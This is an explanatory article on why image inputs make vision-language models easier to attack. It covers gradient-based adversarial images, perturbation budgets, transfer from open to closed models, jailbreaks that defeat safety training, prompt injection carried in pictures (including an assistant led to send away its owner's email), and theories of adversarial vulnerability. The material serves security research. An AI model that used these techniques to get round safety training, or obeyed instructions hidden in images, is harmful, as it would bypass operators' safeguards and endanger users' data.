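# Why image inputs widen the attack surface of language models

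## How does a language model take in an image, and what counts as attacking it through one?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text, such as a chatbot that can answer questions about a photograph, chart or screenshot. In security, a system's *attack surface* is all the places where an outsider can feed something into it and so influence what it does. A text-only language model has one such place, the text it processes. Image input adds another, which Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) called a weak link in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the model processes an image and what an attacker might want to achieve with one.

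### From pixels to embeddings

A language model works on numbers, so text has to be converted first. A tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each embedding is 4,096 numbers long, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). To add image input, a developer needs a way to turn pixels into lists of the same length.

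The traditional way to let a language model take in images is to connect it to an existing image encoder through a small trained layer. The result is called an *adapter-based model*. Google's Gemma 3 is one example, and the figures here come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The picture enters as a grid of 896 by 896 pixels, each consisting of three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue, or about 2.4 million numbers in all. The image encoder cuts the grid into 64 rows of 64 square patches, 4,096 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that encoders of this type flatten each patch into a list, multiply it by a matrix to get a starting vector, and then run all the vectors through layers that mix information between patches. The vector for a patch of fur, for example, comes to include information about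 the animal around it. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors, which reduces the 4,096 to 256. The *projector*, which is a single matrix in Gemma 3, converts each of these to the length of a text embedding. The converted vectors go into the prompt beside the embeddings of the user's words, and the language model processes them all in the same layers. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) similarly describes patch vectors in an older Qwen model as entering the context just as any token's embedding would.

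Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, wrote this path as two short equations for LLaVA, an early open model:

Z = g(X), H = W · Z

X is the picture, g the image encoder, Z the encoder's output, W the projector's matrix, and H the row of embeddings that joins the text. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The first stage of training changed only W, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The second stage trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so LLaVA contains the same CLIP network that anyone can download.

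The language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | image, text) = p(token 1 | image, text) × p(token 2 | image, text, token 1) × …

Because the image appears in every factor, an attacker can change its pixels to shift the probability of each word in the answer.

Newer models connect the two networks in different ways. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector that merges each two-by-two group of encoder outputs into one embedding. The Qwen team also took features from three levels of the encoder and added them to the first three layers of the language model, so image information enters at several layers, while text enters only at the input. They trained only the projector at first, then trained it together with the encoder and the language model, whereas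 Liu and colleagues never trained the encoder.

Text embeddings are looked up in a table rather than computed this way. Vo notes that every text token belongs to a finite vocabulary, whereas a visual embedding is a point in ℝᵈ, the space of all lists of d numbers. Someone who types can only choose rows from the table, so they can't enter the embedding halfway between "cat" and "dog". But raising the red value of one pixel in an image by a single step moves the visual embeddings slightly, perhaps to a point that matches no word, and the projector passes the result straight to the language model. Pixel values also come in steps, 256 per colour, but the steps are small enough for researchers to treat images as continuous.

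### Models trained on images from the start

In an *early-fusion model*, developers train on images and text together from the beginning instead of attaching vision to a finished language model. The simplest version has no image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 14-by-14 patches, passed each through one linear layer and left the rest of the processing to the main network. Meta's Chameleon instead uses a learned image tokenizer, which, according to *MoMa* (2024), converts a 512-by-512 picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed image vocabulary of 8,192 entries. Other researchers use "early fusion" to mean only that training includes images from the start. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, mixed in image data from the first step but kept a ready-made encoder.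 Qwen3.5, which Alibaba trained on text, images and video together, also has a vision encoder.

The field has been moving toward early fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among the early-fusion efforts. But *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the dominant design for understanding images was still a dedicated vision encoder that feeds continuous embeddings to the language model, and it counts Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 among the examples. In its table of recent models, those that use discrete tokens all generate images or sound as well as text. For an attacker, when image training began probably matters less than whether the image reaches the language model as continuous numbers or as discrete tokens. Most models that answer questions about images use continuous numbers.

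### What an attacker optimises

After its first training, a language model continues text in the style of the internet, including its abuse. Developers then train it further, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the two standard methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of tasks and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The part of this work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is called *safety training*. It changes the weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the model is likely to refuse a harmful request and unlikely to answer it, rather than adding a separate filter. An input that lets a user get the harmful answer anyway is called a *jailbreak*.

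Attackers can find such inputs with the same tool that developers use for training, the *gradient*. For any score that depends on the network's output, such as the probability of a particular answer, the gradient lists the rate at which the score would change if each adjustable number increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. During training, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and the score measures the network's errors. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

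An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has optimised to make a model behave as they want. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the phenomenon in image classifiers, where a hardly perceptible change to a picture made a network give it the wrong label. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a one-line method for producing the change:

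η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the network's error on picture x with correct label y and weights θ, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down, for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same small step ε in whichever direction increases the error. This was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

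An attack on a classifier can at worst produce a wrong label, but a vision-language model produces free text, so the attacker has more scores to choose from when optimising an image. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, separate untargeted attacks, which push the output away from the correct one, from targeted attacks, which pull it towards an output the attacker chooses, and treat producing forbidden content as a third aim. A photograph of a note with instructions written on it may also steer a model, but it is not an adversarial example, because it requires no optimisation.

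### Budget, access and transfer

Researchers usually limit how far the altered picture may stray from the original, and they call this limit the *perturbation budget*, ε. Jain and colleagues write it as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and p determines how its size is measured. The most common choice in work on images, p = ∞, caps the change to each pixel value but lets all of them change at once. Setting p = 0 instead counts how many values change, regardless of how much. Budgets for p = ∞ are given as fractions of 255. Qi and colleagues allowed 16/255 in one experiment, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere between 104 and 136. They also ran attacks without a budget, starting from random noise and allowing any valid pixel value.

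What an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. *White-box* access means having the model's weights, as anyone can with an openly released model, and the weights let the attacker compute gradients. *Black-box* access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs, as an ordinary customer of a commercial model does. A black-box attacker can learn from the responses to many queries, or can optimise an image against an open model and try it on the closed one. If the image works on the closed model too, it has *transferred*. Transfer has been known since the start of the field, when Szegedy and colleagues found that a change built for one network could also fool a second network trained on different data. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box access, 4 something in between, and 9 a mixture.

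Studies mostly report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Each study sets its own criterion for success, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word. In one demonstration, Qi and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per instruction and checked by hand whether the model had refused or obeyed.

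### Two attackers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two people who might send a hostile input. One is a user who wants an answer that the model's safety training forbids, and uploads a picture along with the request. The other is a third party who never talks to the model but plants content where someone else's assistant will process it, hoping the assistant will act on it. In their example, an outsider gets an assistant that reads and writes its owner's email to send that email away. Planting instructions this way is called *prompt injection*, and a picture on a web page or in an attachment can carry the instructions just as text can.

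A malicious user and a third-party attacker face different constraints on what the image can look like. The user supplies the image personally and has no one to deceive, so it can be pure static. The operator may run automatic filters over uploads, but those apply a different test from a human eye. A third party has to get the image past an honest person who might delete it, report it or distrust what the assistant does next. Only the third party has a reason to keep the change invisible, so experiments that limit the change to a small budget apply mainly to third-party attacks. For a malicious user, the relevant attacks are those with no limit on the change.

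Even for the third party, the change to the image may not need to be invisible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search for real products or services where an attack would fail unless the altered input were indistinguishable from the original, and the search found no compelling case. A subtle change would help attackers deny the attack or delay its discovery, but they could also make a more visible change or start from a different picture. The paper predates web-browsing assistants by years, but its reasoning still applies. The victim seldom has the original for comparison, so the picture only has to look ordinary. It may not even need to look ordinary where software fetches and processes images that no person sees.

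Either attacker could also work through text. Of the 65 studies in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 involve images or video, but the survey covers only models that accept more than text, so the count reflects where researchers have looked and can't show which route is easier. There are three reasons to think images give an attacker more freedom. There are far more possible images than possible texts that take up the same room in the prompt. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can have a large effect on the output. And an attacker who has gradients can follow them from the answer back to the pixels, whereas a search over words has to jump from one vocabulary entry to another.

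## How much more can an attacker vary in an image than in a text?

In a footnote to their jailbreak study, Qi and colleagues compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. Their example is MiniGPT-4, an open adapter-based model that turns each picture into 32 embeddings, so a picture takes up as much of the prompt as 32 text tokens. The picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all, and each value can be any of 256 whole numbers. The number of possible pictures is therefore

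256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷

For the text, Qi and colleagues assumed a list of 10,000 words. Any of them can stand in each of the 32 positions, which gives

10,000³² = 10¹²⁸

Numbers of this size are easier to compare in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A colour value with 256 options takes 8 bits, and the whole picture takes about 1.2 million. A word from a list of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so the 32-word text takes 425, slightly less than eighteen pixels. Real vocabularies are longer, but one with 50,000 entries would only raise the total for the text to about 500 bits.

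A perturbation budget still leaves the attacker many possible images. With a budget of 16/255, each colour value has at most 33 options, the original and 16 on either side, which gives about 5 bits per value and 759,000 bits for the picture. With a budget of 1/255, each value has up to three options, and the picture still has about 239,000 bits.

An attacker can type more than 32 words, but a text would need about 90,000, roughly the length of a novel, to have as many possible versions as this one small picture. A stronger objection to the comparison is that the language model never receives the pixels.

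### The encoder as a bottleneck

In MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an image passes through an image encoder, a second network called the Q-Former, and a linear layer before it reaches the language model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained only the linear layer and reused the other two parts from an earlier model, BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). The Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer) uses 32 learned query vectors to collect information from the encoder's output, and it produces 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. Li, Li and colleagues call the Q-Former an information bottleneck because they trained it to pass on the visual information most useful for producing text and to drop the rest.

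So the picture reaches the language model as 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, about a sixth as many as there were pixel values. If each number has 16 bits, that makes 393,216 bits. The linear layer then lengthens each vector to match a text embedding, but this adds no variety, because the same 768 numbers determine the longer vector. The corrected count is about a third of the original but still more than 900 times the text's 425 bits, so the footnote's comparison still holds, though the bottleneck weakens it.

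The figure of 393,216 bits is an upper limit, because the attacker chooses pixels and can't set the 24,576 numbers individually. Some combinations of these numbers may not correspond to any image, and the language model may be insensitive to the last few digits of each number. The limit is lower than the 759,000 bits that a budget of 16/255 allows, so at that budget the Q-Former restricts the attacker more than the budget does. With a budget of one step, the budget restricts the attacker more.

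Other designs give very different counts. Li and colleagues also used a version of CLIP that outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for a picture of this size, or about 263,000 numbers, which is more than the picture has pixel values. A model like LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, has no such bottleneck. But the picture takes up about eight times as much of the prompt, and a text of that length has about 3,400 bits instead of 425.

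Meta's Chameleon, which uses discrete image tokens, is at the other extreme. Its image vocabulary has 8,192 entries, so each token carries 13 bits. The 1,024 tokens of a picture therefore carry 13,312 bits, compared with 6.3 million bits in the original pixels. A text of 1,024 words from Qi and colleagues' list carries about 13,600 bits. By this count, a picture in Chameleon has no more possible versions than a text of the same length. The large numbers apply only to models that receive images as continuous embeddings.

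### How much output an embedding can control

Having more possible inputs helps an attacker only if they lead to different outputs. A model might ignore most of the variation in an image, and then the counts above would mean little. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much of the output an attacker can dictate by changing embeddings.

Fort's experiments used text-only models. The model looks up the embeddings of a text as usual, and the attacker then adds arbitrary numbers to the first *a* embeddings. The attacker aims to make the model continue with a particular sequence of *t* tokens when it always picks the most probable next token. Fort calls the altered values activations, a general term for the values inside a network, but in the main experiments they are the input embeddings.

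The theory is a piece of bookkeeping in bits. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᵗ possible continuations of length t, so singling one out takes t · log₂ V bits. On the input side, each embedding consists of d numbers with p bits each, and control of *a* embeddings gives the attacker a · d · p bits. Fort assumed that it always takes the same number of input bits to fix one bit of output. This number is the *attack resistance*, χ. For the longest target that the attacker can force, t_max, the two sides balance:

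χ · t_max · log₂ V = a · d · p

Solving for t_max gives

t_max = κ · a, where κ = d · p / (χ · log₂ V)

The *attack multiplier*, κ, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate with one embedding. Two refinements complete the law. If the attacker controls only a fraction f of the numbers in each embedding, the input bits shrink by that fraction. And if one and the same change has to work in n different contexts, each with its own target, there are n times as many output bits to fix. Hence

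t_max = κ · f · a / n

For example, Pythia-70M, the smallest of the open Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, has embeddings of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. A token from its vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits. If every input bit fixed one output bit (χ = 1), a single embedding could dictate 8,192 / 15.6 ≈ 525 tokens. In the experiments, a single embedding dictated κ = 24.2 tokens, so χ is 525 / 24.2 ≈ 21.7. This means that 8,192 bits of input controlled about 378 bits of output.

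The paper gives the number of possible values of such an embedding as 2²⁰⁴⁸, but 512 numbers of 16 bits each have 2⁸¹⁹² possible values. The printed figure would be correct if each number had 16 possible values rather than 16 bits. The calculation of χ uses the right number, so the error doesn't affect the results.

To measure κ, Fort drew contexts and targets at random from the vocabulary and used gradients to optimise the added numbers, usually for 300 steps. Short targets nearly always succeeded and long ones nearly always failed. t_max is the length at which the fitted success rate fell to 50%. For Pythia-1.4B, Fort tried 12 combinations of a, f and n, and the results fell on a single line when plotted against f · a / n. This is good evidence for the form of the law within one model. Whether χ is the same across models is a separate question, and here are the results:

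| Model | Parameters | Embedding length d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
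| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The abstract calls χ "remarkably constant" between about 16 and 25 for different language models. That range roughly fits the Pythia family, where χ runs from 15 to 25, but the other three models all lie above it, and Microsoft's Phi-1 reaches 49. The theory also predicts that κ grows in proportion to the embedding length d if χ stays fixed. But Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 all have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, and their values of κ differ by a factor of three. The largest Pythia model has longer embeddings than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ. It would be fairer to say that χ is usually between 15 and 30, with exceptions. Even so, one embedding can dictate dozens of tokens in every model tested.

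Fort also tested whether an altered embedding loses its effect when it is further from the target text, which matters for images because a picture often comes well before the text the model will write. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between the embedding and the target made no visible difference. Beyond that, the effect declined slowly, and with 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about 8 tokens.

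### The same attack with words

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens. The search moved from left to right through the first *a* tokens of a 40-token context, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that made the target most likely. Forcing one specific output token took 11.7 input tokens on average, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. The attacker needed about 8 input tokens for each output token, compared with about 1/24 of one token's embedding with free control of the embeddings. Changing embeddings was therefore about 200 times as powerful per prompt position as changing tokens.

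The theory predicts an even larger gap. An embedding in this model has 8,192 bits and a token has 15.6, so the ratio should be 525 if χ is the same for both kinds of attack. But χ was 8.3 for the token attack and 21.7 for the embedding attack, so the two differ by a factor of 2.6. The caption of the paper's comparison table also gives 2.6, although the list of contributions describes the two values as "within a factor of 2". Fort considers the agreement close for such a simple theory. That seems reasonable for a prediction that spans more than two orders of magnitude, though one small model is weak evidence for a general rule.

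Per bit, then, an attacker can control this model more efficiently with tokens than with embeddings. Fort attributes this to training, which prepared the model for tokens and never for arbitrary vectors. Changing one embedding still gives more control than changing one token, because each embedding has so many more bits. The measured difference in efficiency may be too small, since the token search made only one pass without revising earlier choices. A more thorough search could only reduce the number of tokens needed.

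### Later tests of the law

Later work supports the linear part of the law and undermines the constant. On the theoretical side, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved an upper limit of the same form. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, works with finite precision. Suppose that it can't tell two embeddings apart if they differ by less than ε in every number (here ε is a precision and not a perturbation budget), and that all embeddings lie within a distance r of zero. Then there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ distinguishable prompts of m embeddings, and there can't be more outputs than prompts. Since there are Vⁿ texts of length n, some of them must be out of reach as soon as

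n > m · d · log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂ V

This is Fort's law with χ = 1 and with log₂(1 + 2r/ε) in place of p. Meyer and colleagues report that measured limits are within a factor of 10 of the bound. The proof shows that a prompt of a given length can't produce every long text, but it doesn't show that an attacker can produce any particular text below the limit.

The closest thing to an independent test comes from research on text compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text they could store in one input vector. They used the same method as Fort's attack for a different purpose, feeding the vector to a model with fixed weights and optimising the vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model reproduced the text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector, and up to 792 tokens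 of random dictionary words.

Four of their models were Pythia models that Fort had also tested, but the token counts aren't directly comparable. A dictionary word often consists of several tokens, and the later ones are partly predictable from the first, so a token of this random text carries about half as many bits as one of Fort's. Kuratov and colleagues also report the *information gain*, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. Dividing the number of bits in the vector by the information gain on random words gives an equivalent of χ:

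| Model | Embedding length d | χ, Fort | χ, from Kuratov and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 16.3 | 29.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 25.0 | 39.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | – | 30.7 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | – | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | 14.4 |

The values are of the same order as Fort's, which is reassuring because the two studies were set up very differently. Pythia-2.8B is again harder to control than its size would suggest. The newer models have about half the resistance of older ones with embeddings of the same length. Kuratov and colleagues attribute this to better pre-training, meaning more computation, better data and improved architectures. If they are right, χ partly reflects how well developers trained a model, and it has fallen as models improved.

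The same study supports the claim that control grows in proportion to the number of embeddings. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly the longest text it can process. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, a little below the 512 it reproduced from one.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in how Kuratov and colleagues measured success. The earlier study counted a text as reproduced if the model got 99% of the tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens at every step. A model writing on its own has to continue from its own mistakes. When Tarasov and colleagues repeated the procedure with three Llama models, the errors allowed by the 99% threshold were almost all in the first two tokens, and the models reproduced less than 1% of the text when writing on their own.

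Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage. This hardly reduced the capacity of Llama-3.1-8B, which still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average. Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens of book text, up from 160 in the earlier study. A variation in the search procedure raised this to 500 and nearly tripled the figure for another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, from 335 to 957. Converted in the same way as above, the resistance of Pythia-1.4B on book text is 41 in Kuratov and colleagues' data but 20 in Tarasov and colleagues' data, or 17 with the improved search. Since the model is the same in all three cases, measured values of χ depend heavily on the quality of the search. They show how hard a model was to control with one method, and it may be easier to control with a better one.

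Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers, repaired them with a little further training, and measured their capacity again. Capacity rose with the number of layers as well as with the length of the embeddings, so a formula that contains only d, p and V leaves out an important factor.

Their criticism of the 99% threshold may apply to Fort too. In the text, Fort defines a successful attack as one where the model produces the entire target, but the captions label the success curves as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the captions are right, the 50% mark means that half the tokens were correct, and κ overstates how much text an attacker can force word for word.

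### From free vectors to images

Fort mentions image input as a main reason why the results matter in practice, because vision-language models insert image embeddings among the text embeddings. Fort says this lets an attacker modify the embeddings directly, which is an overstatement, since the attacker has to work through the encoder. The law still gives a rough estimate of what an image could do if the encoder were no obstacle. Dividing MiniGPT-4's 393,216 bits by a χ of 21.7 and by 15.6 bits per token gives about 1,200 output tokens that an attacker could dictate. At the measured rate for token replacement, 32 words could dictate about 4 tokens. Both figures depend on the assumption that MiniGPT-4's language model, which has 13 billion parameters in the version that Qi and colleagues attacked, behaves like Pythia-70M. The three experimental studies all optimised vectors, so they don't show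 how many of the 1,200 tokens an attacker could dictate by changing pixels.

Fort tested models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Kuratov and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion, so their results may not hold for larger models. Fort also expected χ to change with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, but didn't test this.

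The targets also differed from those of a real attack. They were random tokens, although Fort's initial experiments with ordinary language gave similar results. More importantly, few attackers need to dictate a hundred exact tokens. A jailbreak only requires the model to comply instead of refusing, and many different answers would do. The choice between complying and refusing is about one bit of information, so if χ for words is around 8, a single word has more than enough bits to control it. The number of possible inputs therefore can't by itself explain why an image should succeed where a text fails. That number matters more for attacks that need specific output, such as a particular web address or a command to another program.

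Forcing a model to output a fixed text is also different from making it obey. When Tarasov and colleagues put one of their optimised vectors in front of an ordinary task, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and it nearly lost the ability to write out correct answers. An attacker who wants competent answers to harmful questions needs an input that removes the refusals but leaves the model's other abilities intact, and χ doesn't measure how hard it is to find one.

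Fort put no limit on the size of the changes and listed limited changes as future work, so the law is most relevant to malicious users. For a third party who keeps changes within 16/255, the remaining 759,000 bits may be misleading, because that count treats every combination of pixel values as a different input. If small changes to the pixels produced only small changes in the embeddings, most of those combinations would have the same effect on the model.

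## Why can changes too small to see alter what the model says?

A picture that looks unchanged can produce a very different output because a network adds up the effects of many small changes. Image files discard any difference in colour smaller than 1/255 of the full range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier therefore should not react to changes below that precision, then shows why even a very simple one can react strongly to them.

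### Adding up many small changes

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To increase the total as much as possible, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push in the same direction, and their effects add up:

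shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

Here n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The budget limits ε, but the shift also grows with n.

For example, a picture for MiniGPT-4 has 150,528 colour values. If a model multiplies each value by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results, changing every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the total raises it by about 5.9. If the total is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat rather than a dog, this turns even odds into about 365 to 1. With only 32 inputs and weights of the same size, the total rises by 0.00125, which leaves the odds almost exactly even.

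Random noise of the same strength does far less, because about half of its changes push the total up and half push it down. In the example with 150,528 inputs, random changes of 1/255 typically shift the total by about 0.015, which is 1/388 of the shift the attack causes. This is why a network can cope with grainy photographs and still fail on an adversarial one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that training on noisy pictures gave almost no protection. Networks trained this way still mislabelled 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

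Most deep networks are built from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. A common one, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of these units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, and its slope changes at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its attacked version and found more of these borders along it than along lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

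That conclusion may be too strong, since a function can bend many times and still rise fairly steadily. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many networks in different ways and found that the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable each one was. The linear account seems to be a good approximation for small changes.

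### Does a larger picture make a network more vulnerable?

The example above assumes that each weight is 0.01 regardless of how many inputs there are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that real networks don't work this way. Before training, developers usually set the weights at random and make them smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√n, and the largest possible shift is

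ε · (1/√n) · n = ε · √n

With this correction, a change of 1/255 shifts the total by about 1.5 with 150,528 inputs and by 0.022 with 32. The larger input still gives the attacker a 69-fold advantage, down from 4,704-fold. Random noise now typically shifts the total by ε, whatever the size of the picture, so only the attacker benefits from the extra inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √n in a broad class of networks with rectified linear units. The proof applies to untrained networks with random weights and doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that most modern image encoders have. To test trained networks, they copied pixels to enlarge the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, from 32 by 32 pixels to as many as 256 by 256. This added no information, and accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew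 with √n and the networks became easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images. Adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked what the best possible classifier could achieve. A picture with n colour values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube. In high dimensions, almost every point in the cube is close to any region that fills at least half of it. So if a classifier gives a certain label to at most half of the cube, most points with that label are close to a point with a different label.

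The pictures that belong to the class might still be safe if they crowd into a small part of the cube, far from its borders. Let U be the highest density of the class's pictures, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole cube. Shafahi and colleagues showed that a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

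1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99%. In a picture with 150,528 values, changing each value by about two thirds of a step gives a distance of 1.

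Two facts limit what this theorem can explain. First, pictures spread evenly over the cube would look like static, and real photographs are far more concentrated. Second, the guarantee is weak for the usual budgets, which cap the change to each value. For a cap of 16/255, the formula gives a probability below zero even if U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged pictures by copying pixels, using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They proved that this can't make the task harder for the best possible classifier, because the distance an attack needs grows in proportion to the distances between pictures. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved roughly as the theorem predicted. Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072.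 The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that vulnerability depends mainly on how varied the data is, not on how many dimensions it has.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe the networks that ordinary training produces, while Shafahi and colleagues describe a limit that applies to every classifier. Both found that enlarging the pictures makes ordinarily trained networks more fragile, and that adversarial training counteracts this. A large number of inputs therefore seems to be a problem for ordinary training, but not to make a robust classifier impossible.

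Copying pixels is artificial, though, because a real high-resolution photograph contains extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank detailed pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures, using four network designs and four ways of training or defending them. In general, the attacks needed smaller changes at higher resolutions, even against defended networks. On pictures of vegetable seeds, undefended classifiers built on CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, were the easiest to fool. Fooling them took a change equivalent to moving 1% to 11% of the colour values by one step, depending on the resolution.

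Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether real pictures meet the theorem's conditions. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box containing all of its pictures. This volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values grew, which makes U so large that the guarantee becomes meaningless. The estimates are rough because most of the pictures were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. Still, they suggest that the theorem gives no reason to expect real photographs to be vulnerable, although experiments show that they are. This fits better with the view that the vulnerability comes from the classifiers, but the researchers consider the question open.

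### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that small changes work because they contain real information about what a picture shows. They define a *feature* as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. It helps classify ordinary pictures, so training encourages the network to use it, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class.

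To test whether such small changes carry useful information, researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels. If the small changes were meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful.

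On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of normal pictures correctly when its wrong training labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong, but this one got 43.7% right. This is strong evidence that small adversarial changes can contain patterns that also help classify normal pictures.

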